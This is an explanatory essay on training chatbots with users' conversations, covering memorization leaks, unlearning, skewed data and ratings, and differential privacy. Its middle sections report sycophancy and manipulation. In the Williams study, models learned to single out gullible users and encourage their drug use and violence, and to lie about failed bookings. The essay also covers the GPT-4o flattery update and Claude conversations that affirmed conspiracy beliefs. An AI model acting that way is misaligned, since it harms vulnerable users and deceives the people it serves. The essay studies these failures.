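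The closest case is Lee Luda (also known as Iruda), a South Korean chatbot. Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times* that it gave users real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had taken private messages from people who used its dating advice apps. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains that the company trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages and gave it a database of 100 million real messages to choose its replies from, so it could reveal a message without having memorized it. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) and rejected its argument that users had consented by accepting a clause about "New Service Development."

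Other incidents were ordinary data leaks. In March 2023, a fault exposed some ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details to other users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The Decoder reported that another user found strangers' conversations in his chat history, which is different from a model producing them in an answer. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that an exposed storage system at the AI service 302.ai contained more than 144,000 chat logs.

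Some leaks happen as the user types. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites, including health and legal ones. Nine sent users' exact prompts to outside tracking companies, and 21 sent conversation titles. For now, the nurse has better-documented reasons to worry about a website's trackers and storage than about what a model memorizes.

The lack of a known case is modest evidence that obvious leaks from memory are rare. More than a billion people use AI, and some of them would probably notice if chatbots often produced strangers' names and medical histories. The lack of a known case is much weaker evidence against occasional leaks. If a chatbot described a pregnant nurse on lithium, the reader could not tell whether she was real. Only the company could check the story against its training data. Someone who extracted a record on purpose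 would also have little reason to announce it.

### Can a model forget?

A trained model has no separate record of the nurse's conversation that a developer could find and delete, the way they could in a database. Training on her conversation changes many weights slightly, and other conversations change the same weights. Each later training step starts from weights her conversation helped produce, so subtracting her original update would not undo its effects on those later steps.

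The sure way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on that conversation. This is practical for a small clinical model but very expensive for a frontier model that receives deletion requests every day. The FTC's model-deletion settlements avoid the problem by requiring companies to destroy the whole model. Differential privacy is meant to prevent the problem by limiting each record's influence during training.

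Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on new tasks and compared which passages from public clinical guidelines it could reproduce before and after. With short prompts, 72% of the passages it reproduced at either point appeared both times. With long prompts, 87% did.

Unlearning methods try to remove specific information without full retraining. Szep and colleagues tested one called UnDial, which trains the model to give the unwanted tokens a lower probability. Over several runs with their small model, it reduced the average number of names they could extract, given the first letter, from 45.6 to 29.0. No method they tried reduced extraction by much more than 40%. When they used UnDial on a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of extracted names rose from 48 to 51, and the model became noticeably worse at its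 medical task.

The researchers used UnDial on one set of names and then tried to extract a different set, to measure whether the model would become less likely to reveal names in general. This was a harder test than a normal deletion request, and it does not show how well UnDial would remove one particular patient from the model.

Another approach worked better on the larger model. Training it with DPO to prefer text with the names masked reduced extracted names from 48 to 3. But a model trained this way may still store names that it no longer outputs.

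Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, took models that had memorized people's email addresses but rarely revealed them, then trained them on harmless facts that included no personal information. The share of addresses that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, could recall rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. They had not applied an unlearning method first, so this does not prove that unlearned data would return, but it shows that a model may still contain data that an extraction test fails to recover. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) similarly describes how fine-tuning on new data led ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

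Unlearning is also difficult for a company that has promised to delete a chat, because methods like UnDial need the text that the model should forget. The company also needs that text to check the result. If it deleted the nurse's conversation after 30 days, as she asked, it might be unable to make the model forget it.

A more practical remedy is to leave her conversation out of the next model and retire the old one. This works only if the new model does not start from the old one's weights or learn from its outputs. Barbero and colleagues trained a new model on text they had extracted from an existing one, and it performed about as well on most tests. A company could pass on memorized text in the same way, without using the original conversation again.

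## Whose conversations shape the model, and what does their approval teach it?

A model may memorize only a few of its training conversations, but any of them can influence how it answers. The users whose conversations companies collect are not a cross-section of the public, and only some of them rate the answers they get. When the conversation is about illness or distress, those who do may approve of bad answers.

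### How selection shrinks a group

The nurse's conversation can reach a training set only if she uses a consumer version of the product and has not opted out. Contracts usually keep business and hospital users' conversations out of training. If the developer wants feedback as well as text, she must also react to an answer. The conversation must then pass filters for personal details, unsafe content and poor quality.

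Differences between groups multiply from one step to the next. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and 60% of its members opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the group supplies this share of the data:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.04}{0.85} \approx 4.7\%$$

The table continues the example with more invented rates.

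| Step | What happens | The group's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Everyone uses the product equally | 10 |
| Opt-out | 60% of the group leave, and 10% of the others | 4.7 |
| Feedback | Remaining members react to answers half as often as the others | 2.4 |
| Filters | Filters remove half of the group's rated conversations and none of the others' | 1.2 |

To bring the group back to 10%, the developer would have to count each of the group's remaining conversations nine times, and this repetition would make the model more likely to memorize them. The developer would also have to know who belonged to the group. Even then, the members who stayed might differ from those who left.

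Health researchers already have the problem of opt-outs skewing their data. *National data opt out programme*, a study of maternity statistics in England, used a simulation to show that opt-outs distort results most for outcomes that are less common but often more serious. Weighting the data could correct some of this, but only with detailed data on who had opted out, which the National Health Service (NHS) did not publish.

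### Who talks to chatbots about health and distress?

In February 2026, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post about a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans, reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from people who had given their age. Young people may be more willing to give their age, so their share of all messages could be lower. Still, older people have more illnesses and take more medications, so chatbot logs probably contain too few of the most complicated medical questions.

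The evidence on gender is mixed. By June 2025, slightly more of ChatGPT's active users had typically feminine names than typically masculine ones. In Britain, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that men were more likely than women to be regular chatbot users.

KFF's polling suggests that young and uninsured Americans are especially likely to turn to chatbots for mental health. DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague or clinician. The figure was 43% among users with children at home and 25% among the rest. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative to the main chatbots, so it had an interest in these results.

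Few conversations involve someone in serious trouble. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety.

Contracts probably further increase the share of training conversations that come from people without professional care. When a clinic pays for an assistant, its contract keeps patients' conversations out of training, but that contract doesn't cover people who ask a free chatbot because they can't get an appointment.

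### Who opts out, and who reacts?

For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Of the participants shown a description of a training opt-out, 14% had used one. Each participant saw four of nine privacy controls, so the figure represents only about 22 people, but it is well above the "negligible" number OpenAI reported for Canada in 2023.

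Deletion controls increased participants' willingness to confide in a chatbot more than a training opt-out did, partly because participants had trouble understanding what the opt-out would do. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. This supports the Canadian regulators' doubts about treating a low opt-out rate as approval.

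No company appears to have published opt-out rates by age, income or health, so the 60% in the worked example is a guess. NHS records offer a rough comparison. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* found that some groups of patients opted out more often than others, and *NHS national data opt-outs* cites an earlier analysis in which Black patients opted out more often than White or Asian patients. Such differences matter much less when few people opt out. Few had done so by May 2021, and a large research database that excluded those people still broadly resembled the UK population.

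Ratings appear to be rarer than opt-outs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chatbot for software developers and found that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of its answers. An AI developer that trains on these ratings learns from a few people's reactions to a few answers. There seems to be no public evidence on whether people discussing mental health rate answers more often than people fixing a spreadsheet, or on how many sensitive conversations the filters remove.

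Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories and users' demographics in four countries, and they knew of no other such collection on a similar scale in any of them.

Averages can also hide people who do give feedback. In a collection of emotional support conversations, help-seekers rated their supporter's messages from one to five stars. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put 18.6% of the conversations in a "minority" because no more than 60% of their ratings were above three stars. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the grouping doesn't account for the help-seekers' age or background. But a model trained to raise the average rating could do so by pleasing the satisfied majority more, without helping the rest.

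### Why approval misleads in care

Suppose the nurse had asked the chatbot to confirm that she could stop taking lithium that day. She might give a thumbs-down to a good answer because it disappointed her, and a thumbs-up to one that agreed with her. Any relapse would come weeks after the rating. A psychiatrist who disappoints her can see at the next visit whether the advice worked, but the rating system includes no follow-up.

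Approval is a better guide to an answer's quality when the user can check the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. Someone who has been comforted may approve out of gratitude to the listener. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that software that judged users' satisfaction found about seven good interactions for every bad one when people were expressing themselves, but only about two for every bad one when they sought technical help. Gratitude could help explain this difference, which does not show that ChatGPT is better at emotional support than at technical help.

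People may also gladly follow advice that doesn't benefit them. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversations with AI, and neither found a clear long-term benefit for users' psychological health or well-being.

### An early experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns if some users reward harmful answers. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so the study used other language models to simulate the users and rate the answers.

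The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to the simulated users, collected the users' ratings, and trained it on those ratings with KTO. In the therapy-talk setting, a user described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved if the model encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

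Few real clients would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which most simulated users preferred good advice. Even when only 2% could be swayed, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still advising the rest properly.

Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of gets all 100. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for identifying the two users it can harm and encouraging them.

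Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy-talk, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in a travel-booking task, where the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, training on the filtered conversations led it to talk users out of the trip instead. When only 2% of users could be swayed, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different after training.

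Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, and wrote background details to distinguish them. In the main version, these details implied the users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, although the result did not depend on those particular clues. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist and the model can recognize them. It doesn't measure how many real users are like this. But the nurse's diagnosis, her fear of relapse and her earlier chats could all serve as clues, and a memory feature would supply more.

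### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Something similar, though much milder, happened in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published two explanations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of them, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

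A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had included newer training data and changes to memory as well as the reward signal based on those ratings. Each change had looked helpful when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It called this an early assessment, and neither this account nor the earlier one includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

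User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off," but none of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. A company that trains a model to win approval and then uses approval to check the result will tend to miss flattery.

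OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes the model affirming someone who pretended to have an eating disorder. OpenAI also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

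OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good, but it did not promise to stop using ratings.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on these "Love" reactions and tested the results on real users. This study isolates the effect of approval much better than the GPT-4o episode, because the three chatbots it compared differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts.

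People gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often when saying goodbye. The team at Meta used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to train a reward model that predicts whether an answer will get a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
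|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation, because farewells had often earned hearts in the training data. Safety scores fell too. These results, especially at the highest weight, are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that training increased hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety."

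The reward model also penalized some justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that declines their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to correct the problem. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbots trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and ended about half as many answers with a question. Many of the missing questions were probably filler, such as "How can I help you further?" But in one published example, a user was unhappy, and the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that described tough times as temporary and listed places to get help. That answer left out the question "What's on your mind?", which a therapist might want to ask before offering encouragement.

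Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Continued use is a sign of satisfaction for a company, but in mental health support it could also be a sign of dependence. The study did not measure whether users felt better.

### What people approve of at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They searched for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over important personal decisions. In one pattern, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, and in another it wrote messages that the user sent to a partner word for word.

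Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings remained high even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on its advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, probably because many of them already regretted doing so. A thumbs-down can therefore catch some harm, but only if the user recognizes the harm before rating the conversation.

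Sharma and colleagues' data show that users often do not mark down harmful advice, which is enough to make raw ratings unsafe as the main training signal. The data do not prove that people prefer such advice, because users choose whether to rate a conversation and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

A reward model trained on more than users' ratings did somewhat better in another test. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such behavior, and the reward model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. It picked problematic answers about as often as random selection would have, so it neither screened them out nor favored them, as training on users' ratings might have led it to do.

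### Should distressed users' conversations be included?

A developer that trains on distressed users' conversations exposes those users when they are least able to weigh the risk. If it also trains on their ratings, it may teach the model to tell people in crisis what they want to hear.

Leaving these conversations out may make the model respond worst to the people who most need good responses. Average test scores might not reveal this. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a million conversations would include about 3,300 with a severely vulnerable user, and removing them would hardly affect a general benchmark. The filter would also make mistakes. If it looked for words such as "lithium" or "suicide," it would remove nurses' routine questions and miss people who describe despair in other words.

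Asking for consent helps limit exposure, but it could skew the sample further and change what people say. Kwesi and colleagues cite research on a "control paradox," in which people given more control over their data disclose more and end up at greater risk. A consent setting that reassures someone could lead her to tell a chatbot things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

The dilemma is easier to handle if the developer separates a distressed user's words from her approval. Her question shows what people in her position ask and how they phrase it, but her thumbs-up is much weaker evidence of which answer was good. With her permission, a developer could keep the question and have someone qualified judge the answers. This would remove most of the incentive to flatter her, though whoever reads the conversation would still see what she wrote. Technical privacy protections can reduce that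 exposure, but they tend to reduce accuracy most for small groups.

There is less reason to ignore ratings for ordinary requests. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a recipe that left out an ingredient, training on that rating is unlikely to hurt anyone. Developers could reasonably use ratings freely for recipes and code, and give them little or no weight when the conversation concerns someone's health or state of mind.

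### Who bears the risk, and who gains?

When a company turns patients' conversations into a commercial product, the patients bear most of the privacy risk. Talkspace built Tee using archived data from therapy that patients, or their employers and insurers, had already paid for. Its shareholders have since sold the business, but nothing in the published terms gives patients a share of what their conversations helped create.

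The best defense of this arrangement is that doctors have always learned from earlier patients. The nurse's psychiatrist knows how to manage lithium in pregnancy because other women's cases are on record, and the nurse owes something to the women who will later ask the same question. A good chatbot could also help people who can't afford a therapist. This defense is convincing only if the product helps patients and the people who supplied the data can use it. Medical researchers are also expected to publish what they learn, while a company can keep its model and data private.

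Many patients would contribute if asked. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of 15 studies, found that an average of 84% of people agreed to let scientists reuse their health records when researchers asked first. They were agreeing to scientific research, so the figure may not apply to training a company's chatbot. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI companies training on their conversations.

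Paying contributors would share some of the gains, but it would attract people who need the money, as the $50 offer for therapy recordings probably did. The nurse would also receive money for her sister's medical history. Users may not welcome discounts either. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of American ChatGPT users, found that they rejected trading personal data for premium features.

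A company could instead give contributors a better product and show them the improvement. If it trains on health conversations from Pakistan, for example, it could have Pakistani clinicians check the new model's answers to local patients' questions and publish the error rate alongside the rate for American patients. It could do the same for pregnant women with bipolar disorder, who would then know whether the chatbot had become safer for them.

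## Can a model learn from conversations without exposing them?

Differential privacy restricts what a finished model can reveal by putting a provable limit on how much any single conversation can change it during training. Federated learning and hardware-isolated computing are meant instead to prevent the developer from accessing raw conversations during training. Developers of phone keyboards already use some of these methods to train models on user data. No developer of a leading chatbot appears to have said publicly that it uses them in post-training, and experiments suggest that the model would learn less from the conversations than it otherwise could.

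### A limit on one conversation's influence

Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with the nurse's lithium conversation in the data and once without it. Differential privacy requires the two results to be so alike that an observer would struggle to tell which data the company had used. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

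| Symbol | Meaning | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | The training method, including its randomness | The company's training run |
| $D$, $D'$ | Two data sets that differ by one record, in either order | The data with and without her conversation |
| $O$ | Any set of possible results | All the models that would reveal her diagnosis |
| $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) | The limit on how far the two probabilities can differ; smaller is more private | At 1, her data can make such a model at most 2.7 times as likely |
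| $\delta$ (delta) | A small extra allowance on top of that limit | Ideally far less than one in the number of conversations |

Suppose training without her conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. With delta at 0, including her conversation could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million at epsilon 1, but to almost 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, at epsilon 8.

The same arithmetic limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a user's conversation was in the training data can become at most 73% sure at epsilon 1, but 99.97% sure at epsilon 8. Researchers often use epsilon 8, and membership tests can still work better than chance at that setting. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on German Wikipedia text at epsilon 8.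 The tests scored 0.77 or 0.82, depending on the fine-tuning method, where 0.5 is chance.

Delta matters as much as epsilon. A method that published each conversation in full with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with epsilon 0 and delta $10^{-5}$. Given a million conversations, it would publish about ten.

Differential privacy doesn't hide what the model could have learned without the nurse's data. If thousands of conversations show that pregnant women fear stopping lithium, the model can learn this, and a colleague who knows about the nurse's prescription can infer that she probably fears it too. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the stored log from a hacker, a court or a contractor.

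### Private gradient descent, step by step

In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The usual private version is called DP-SGD. As Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, set it out, each round selects records at random and then limits and blurs their effect. With conversations as the records, it works like this:

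1. Select conversations at random, giving each the same small chance of taking part.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g$ for each one.
3. Clip every gradient that is longer than a fixed length $C$, using $\bar{g} = g \cdot \min(1,\, C/\lVert g \rVert)$. If the nurse's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with $C = 1$ it shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A recipe's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5 and stays as it is.
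4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise is proportional to $C$, the most that one conversation can contribute.
5. Divide by the expected number of conversations and update the model's weights.
6. Count the privacy spent so far, and stop when it reaches the chosen limit.

The count depends on the amount of noise relative to $C$, the share of conversations used in each round, the number of rounds and delta. After training ends, the guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the model, unless they go back to the private data.

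Private training needs so much data at once because of the noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times $C$ for each parameter, which across a billion parameters adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as $C$. Sixty-four clipped gradients could have a combined length of at most 64 times $C$, so almost all of the update would be noise. Google instead used about 518,000 text sequences in each round.

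Computing separate gradients also takes a lot of time and memory. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO on a model with 3 billion parameters and needed more than 80 GB of memory on each processor.

### One conversation or one person?

The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. Suppose a company promises epsilon 1 per conversation, with no delta, and the nurse has had 20 conversations. Removing them one at a time multiplies the allowed ratio by $e$ each time, so the nurse herself is guaranteed only epsilon 20:

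$$e^{20 \times 1} \approx 485{,}000{,}000$$

The company could become 485 million times as likely to produce a model that exposes her and still keep its promise. Actual leakage would probably be far smaller, but her protection would then come almost entirely from luck or good engineering rather than from the guarantee.

Delta grows too. For $k$ records, Zhao and colleagues give a limit of $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With 20 conversations and a delta of $10^{-5}$ for each, the limit is about 36,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

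Protecting each record gives people uneven protection when some contribute more records than others, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They compare two ways to protect the whole user. The first applies the multiplication above, which works better if the developer limits how many records each person contributes. The second combines a user's gradients and clips the result once, so the nurse's 20 conversations together have no more influence than a single clipped gradient. Meta's persona method would need user-level protection because it draws on several conversations by the same person.

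Published privacy guarantees usually cover much less than all of one person's data. VaultGemma's covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would fill about ten sequences, weakening the guarantee from an epsilon of 2 to about 20.

### What private training costs

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to apply differential privacy to the whole process of learning from human preferences. They used DP-SGD for supervised fine-tuning, then for training a reward model, then for reinforcement learning. Their largest model, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), scored 3.20 at epsilon 4 and 3.32 without differential privacy when it learned to write positive film reviews, with an existing model as the judge. When it learned from human preferences between summaries, the scores were 1.06 and 1.49.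 They assumed that each person contributed to only one of the three stages, but a chatbot user could easily contribute to all of them.

VaultGemma was trained under a stricter privacy limit, epsilon 2, which applied to all of its original training. Google's tests detected no memorization. But the model answered only 11.2% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for a Google model of similar size trained without such a limit. Google says VaultGemma's overall quality is comparable to that of models trained without privacy limits about five years earlier.

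Private training makes a model worse at trivia because it is meant to keep the model from retaining anything that appears only once. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that did not exist when it was first trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of its claims on AI topics that were correct from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning at epsilon 8 lowered it slightly, to 31.6%. The private models also stated more falsehoods instead of omitting facts they hadn't learned.

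In controlled tests, a private model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times. This may keep the model from learning about the nurse's sister's hospital stay, but it may also keep it from learning about an uncommon drug interaction that only three users mention. Private training can also make a model's writing less fluent. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) found that models tuned under stronger privacy wrote text at least 77% shorter and 9% less grammatical.

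The experiment closest to the nurse's situation used doctor-patient dialogues. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters through all three stages, with a total epsilon of 1 to 7. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the private versions scored between 53.6% and 55.2%. The model had scored 55.4% before this training, and reached 63.6% after the same training without privacy. Like the original model, the private versions answered "yes" to nearly everything. At epsilon 7, the model correctly answered 95.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 4.6% of those whose answer was "no."

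Bhujel nevertheless calls the loss in quality modest, partly because a panel of AI judges preferred the private model's answers to those of a non-private one. The non-private model had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the loss from privacy from the benefit of the private model's extra training. The membership tests are also largely inconclusive, because they did little better than chance on both the private and non-private models.

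DPO performs poorly under DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. When Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD at epsilon 16 to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the model favored the answer people preferred in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Their own method, PrivDPO, reached 63.6% at a stricter epsilon of 1, against 64.8% for the non-private model in that comparison. It also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

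PrivDPO does so well because it protects only the person's choice between the two answers and treats the prompt and both answers as public. This could suit paid raters who judge invented prompts on politics or religion. If a developer used it on the nurse's conversation, it would hide that she disliked the vague answer but would not protect her diagnosis.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also limits the protection, here to the training of the reward model. That model then picks the best of several answers from an unchanged chatbot. The approach is attractive because reward models pass on so little text. But if a developer then trains the chatbot on the nurse's prompts, that step needs its own protection.

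Zhao and colleagues apply differential privacy to training on problems with checkable answers. Their model writes several answers to each problem, and they clip the combined gradient of those answers once, so generating more answers doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. At epsilon 8, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 85% of the gain from non-private training on one set of math problems, 90% on another, and 45% on a test of common sense.

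The table compares the fine-tuning results by how much of the improvement from ordinary training remained when the researchers made the training private. For Jiang and colleagues' results, improvement is measured from chance-level performance.

| Work | What the model had to learn | Parameters | Epsilon | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Writing positive film reviews | 774 million | 4 | 97% |
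| Wu and colleagues | Summaries that people prefer | 774 million | 4 | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grade-school math | 1.5 billion | 8 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Common-sense questions | 1.5 billion | 8 | 45% |
| Jiang and colleagues (DP-SGD) | Which answer people prefer | 3 billion | 16 | 36% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Facts from new science articles | 6 billion | 8 | 35% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Facts from new AI articles | 6 billion | 8 | None |
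| Bhujel | Medical dialogue, tested on PubMedQA | 8 billion | 7 | None |

These tasks and scores differ too much to rank the methods, but they suggest that private training teaches general habits better than specific knowledge. A developer could plausibly use it to make a chatbot less vague or more willing to ask a follow-up question, but it would be a poor way to teach the chatbot about lithium in pregnancy.

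Frontier models might lose less than these small ones, since Wu and colleagues found that the noise generally degraded larger models less. The method is also improving, though *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes substantial quality loss as still common.

### Who loses the most accuracy?

In the worked example, clipping shrank the nurse's gradient from 5 to 1, so she lost four-fifths of her influence, while the recipe lost none. Unusual conversations tend to produce long gradients because the model predicts them badly, so clipping affects them most. A small group also has fewer examples, which makes its patterns harder to detect through the noise.

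*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first showed that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups and widened existing gaps. Its tasks included recognizing faces and judging the sentiment of text. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) later found that private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 points for an underrepresented one.

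The same work also found that, on two data sets about people, the minority group did not always lose more. Besides group size, the difficulty of a group's examples and the type of model matter.

Groups for whom a model is less accurate may also get weaker privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate epsilon for each training example, since the official figure is a worst case that many examples never reach. In one test with photographs of faces, the average epsilon was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Examples that are hard to learn keep producing large gradients, which have more effect on the trained model.

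Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and chatbots may behave differently. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found only a few medical studies that tested for such gaps, and their results varied by setting. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) reports that a smoother form of clipping narrowed the gaps between groups in tests that included hospital text. A developer could check for the problem by comparing private and non-private versions of its chatbot on questions from small patient groups, but it would need enough of those questions and enough people qualified to judge the answers.

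### Training where the data are

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to each participant, which could be a phone or a hospital. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The server averages the results and sends out the new model for another round. Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, write the averaging step as:

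$$\theta^{t} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |D_j|}\, \theta_i^{t}$$

Here $\theta_i^t$ is participant $i$'s version of the weights in round $t$, $|D_i|$ is the number of examples it holds, and $N$ is the number of participants. Suppose three clinics hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 conversations, and their training would change one weight by +0.10, −0.20 and +0.40. The server changes it by 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.04, or +0.04. The smallest clinic's change is the largest, but it counts for only a tenth of the average. If that clinic is the only one that treats pregnant women with bipolar disorder, the shared model may not learn much from their conversations.

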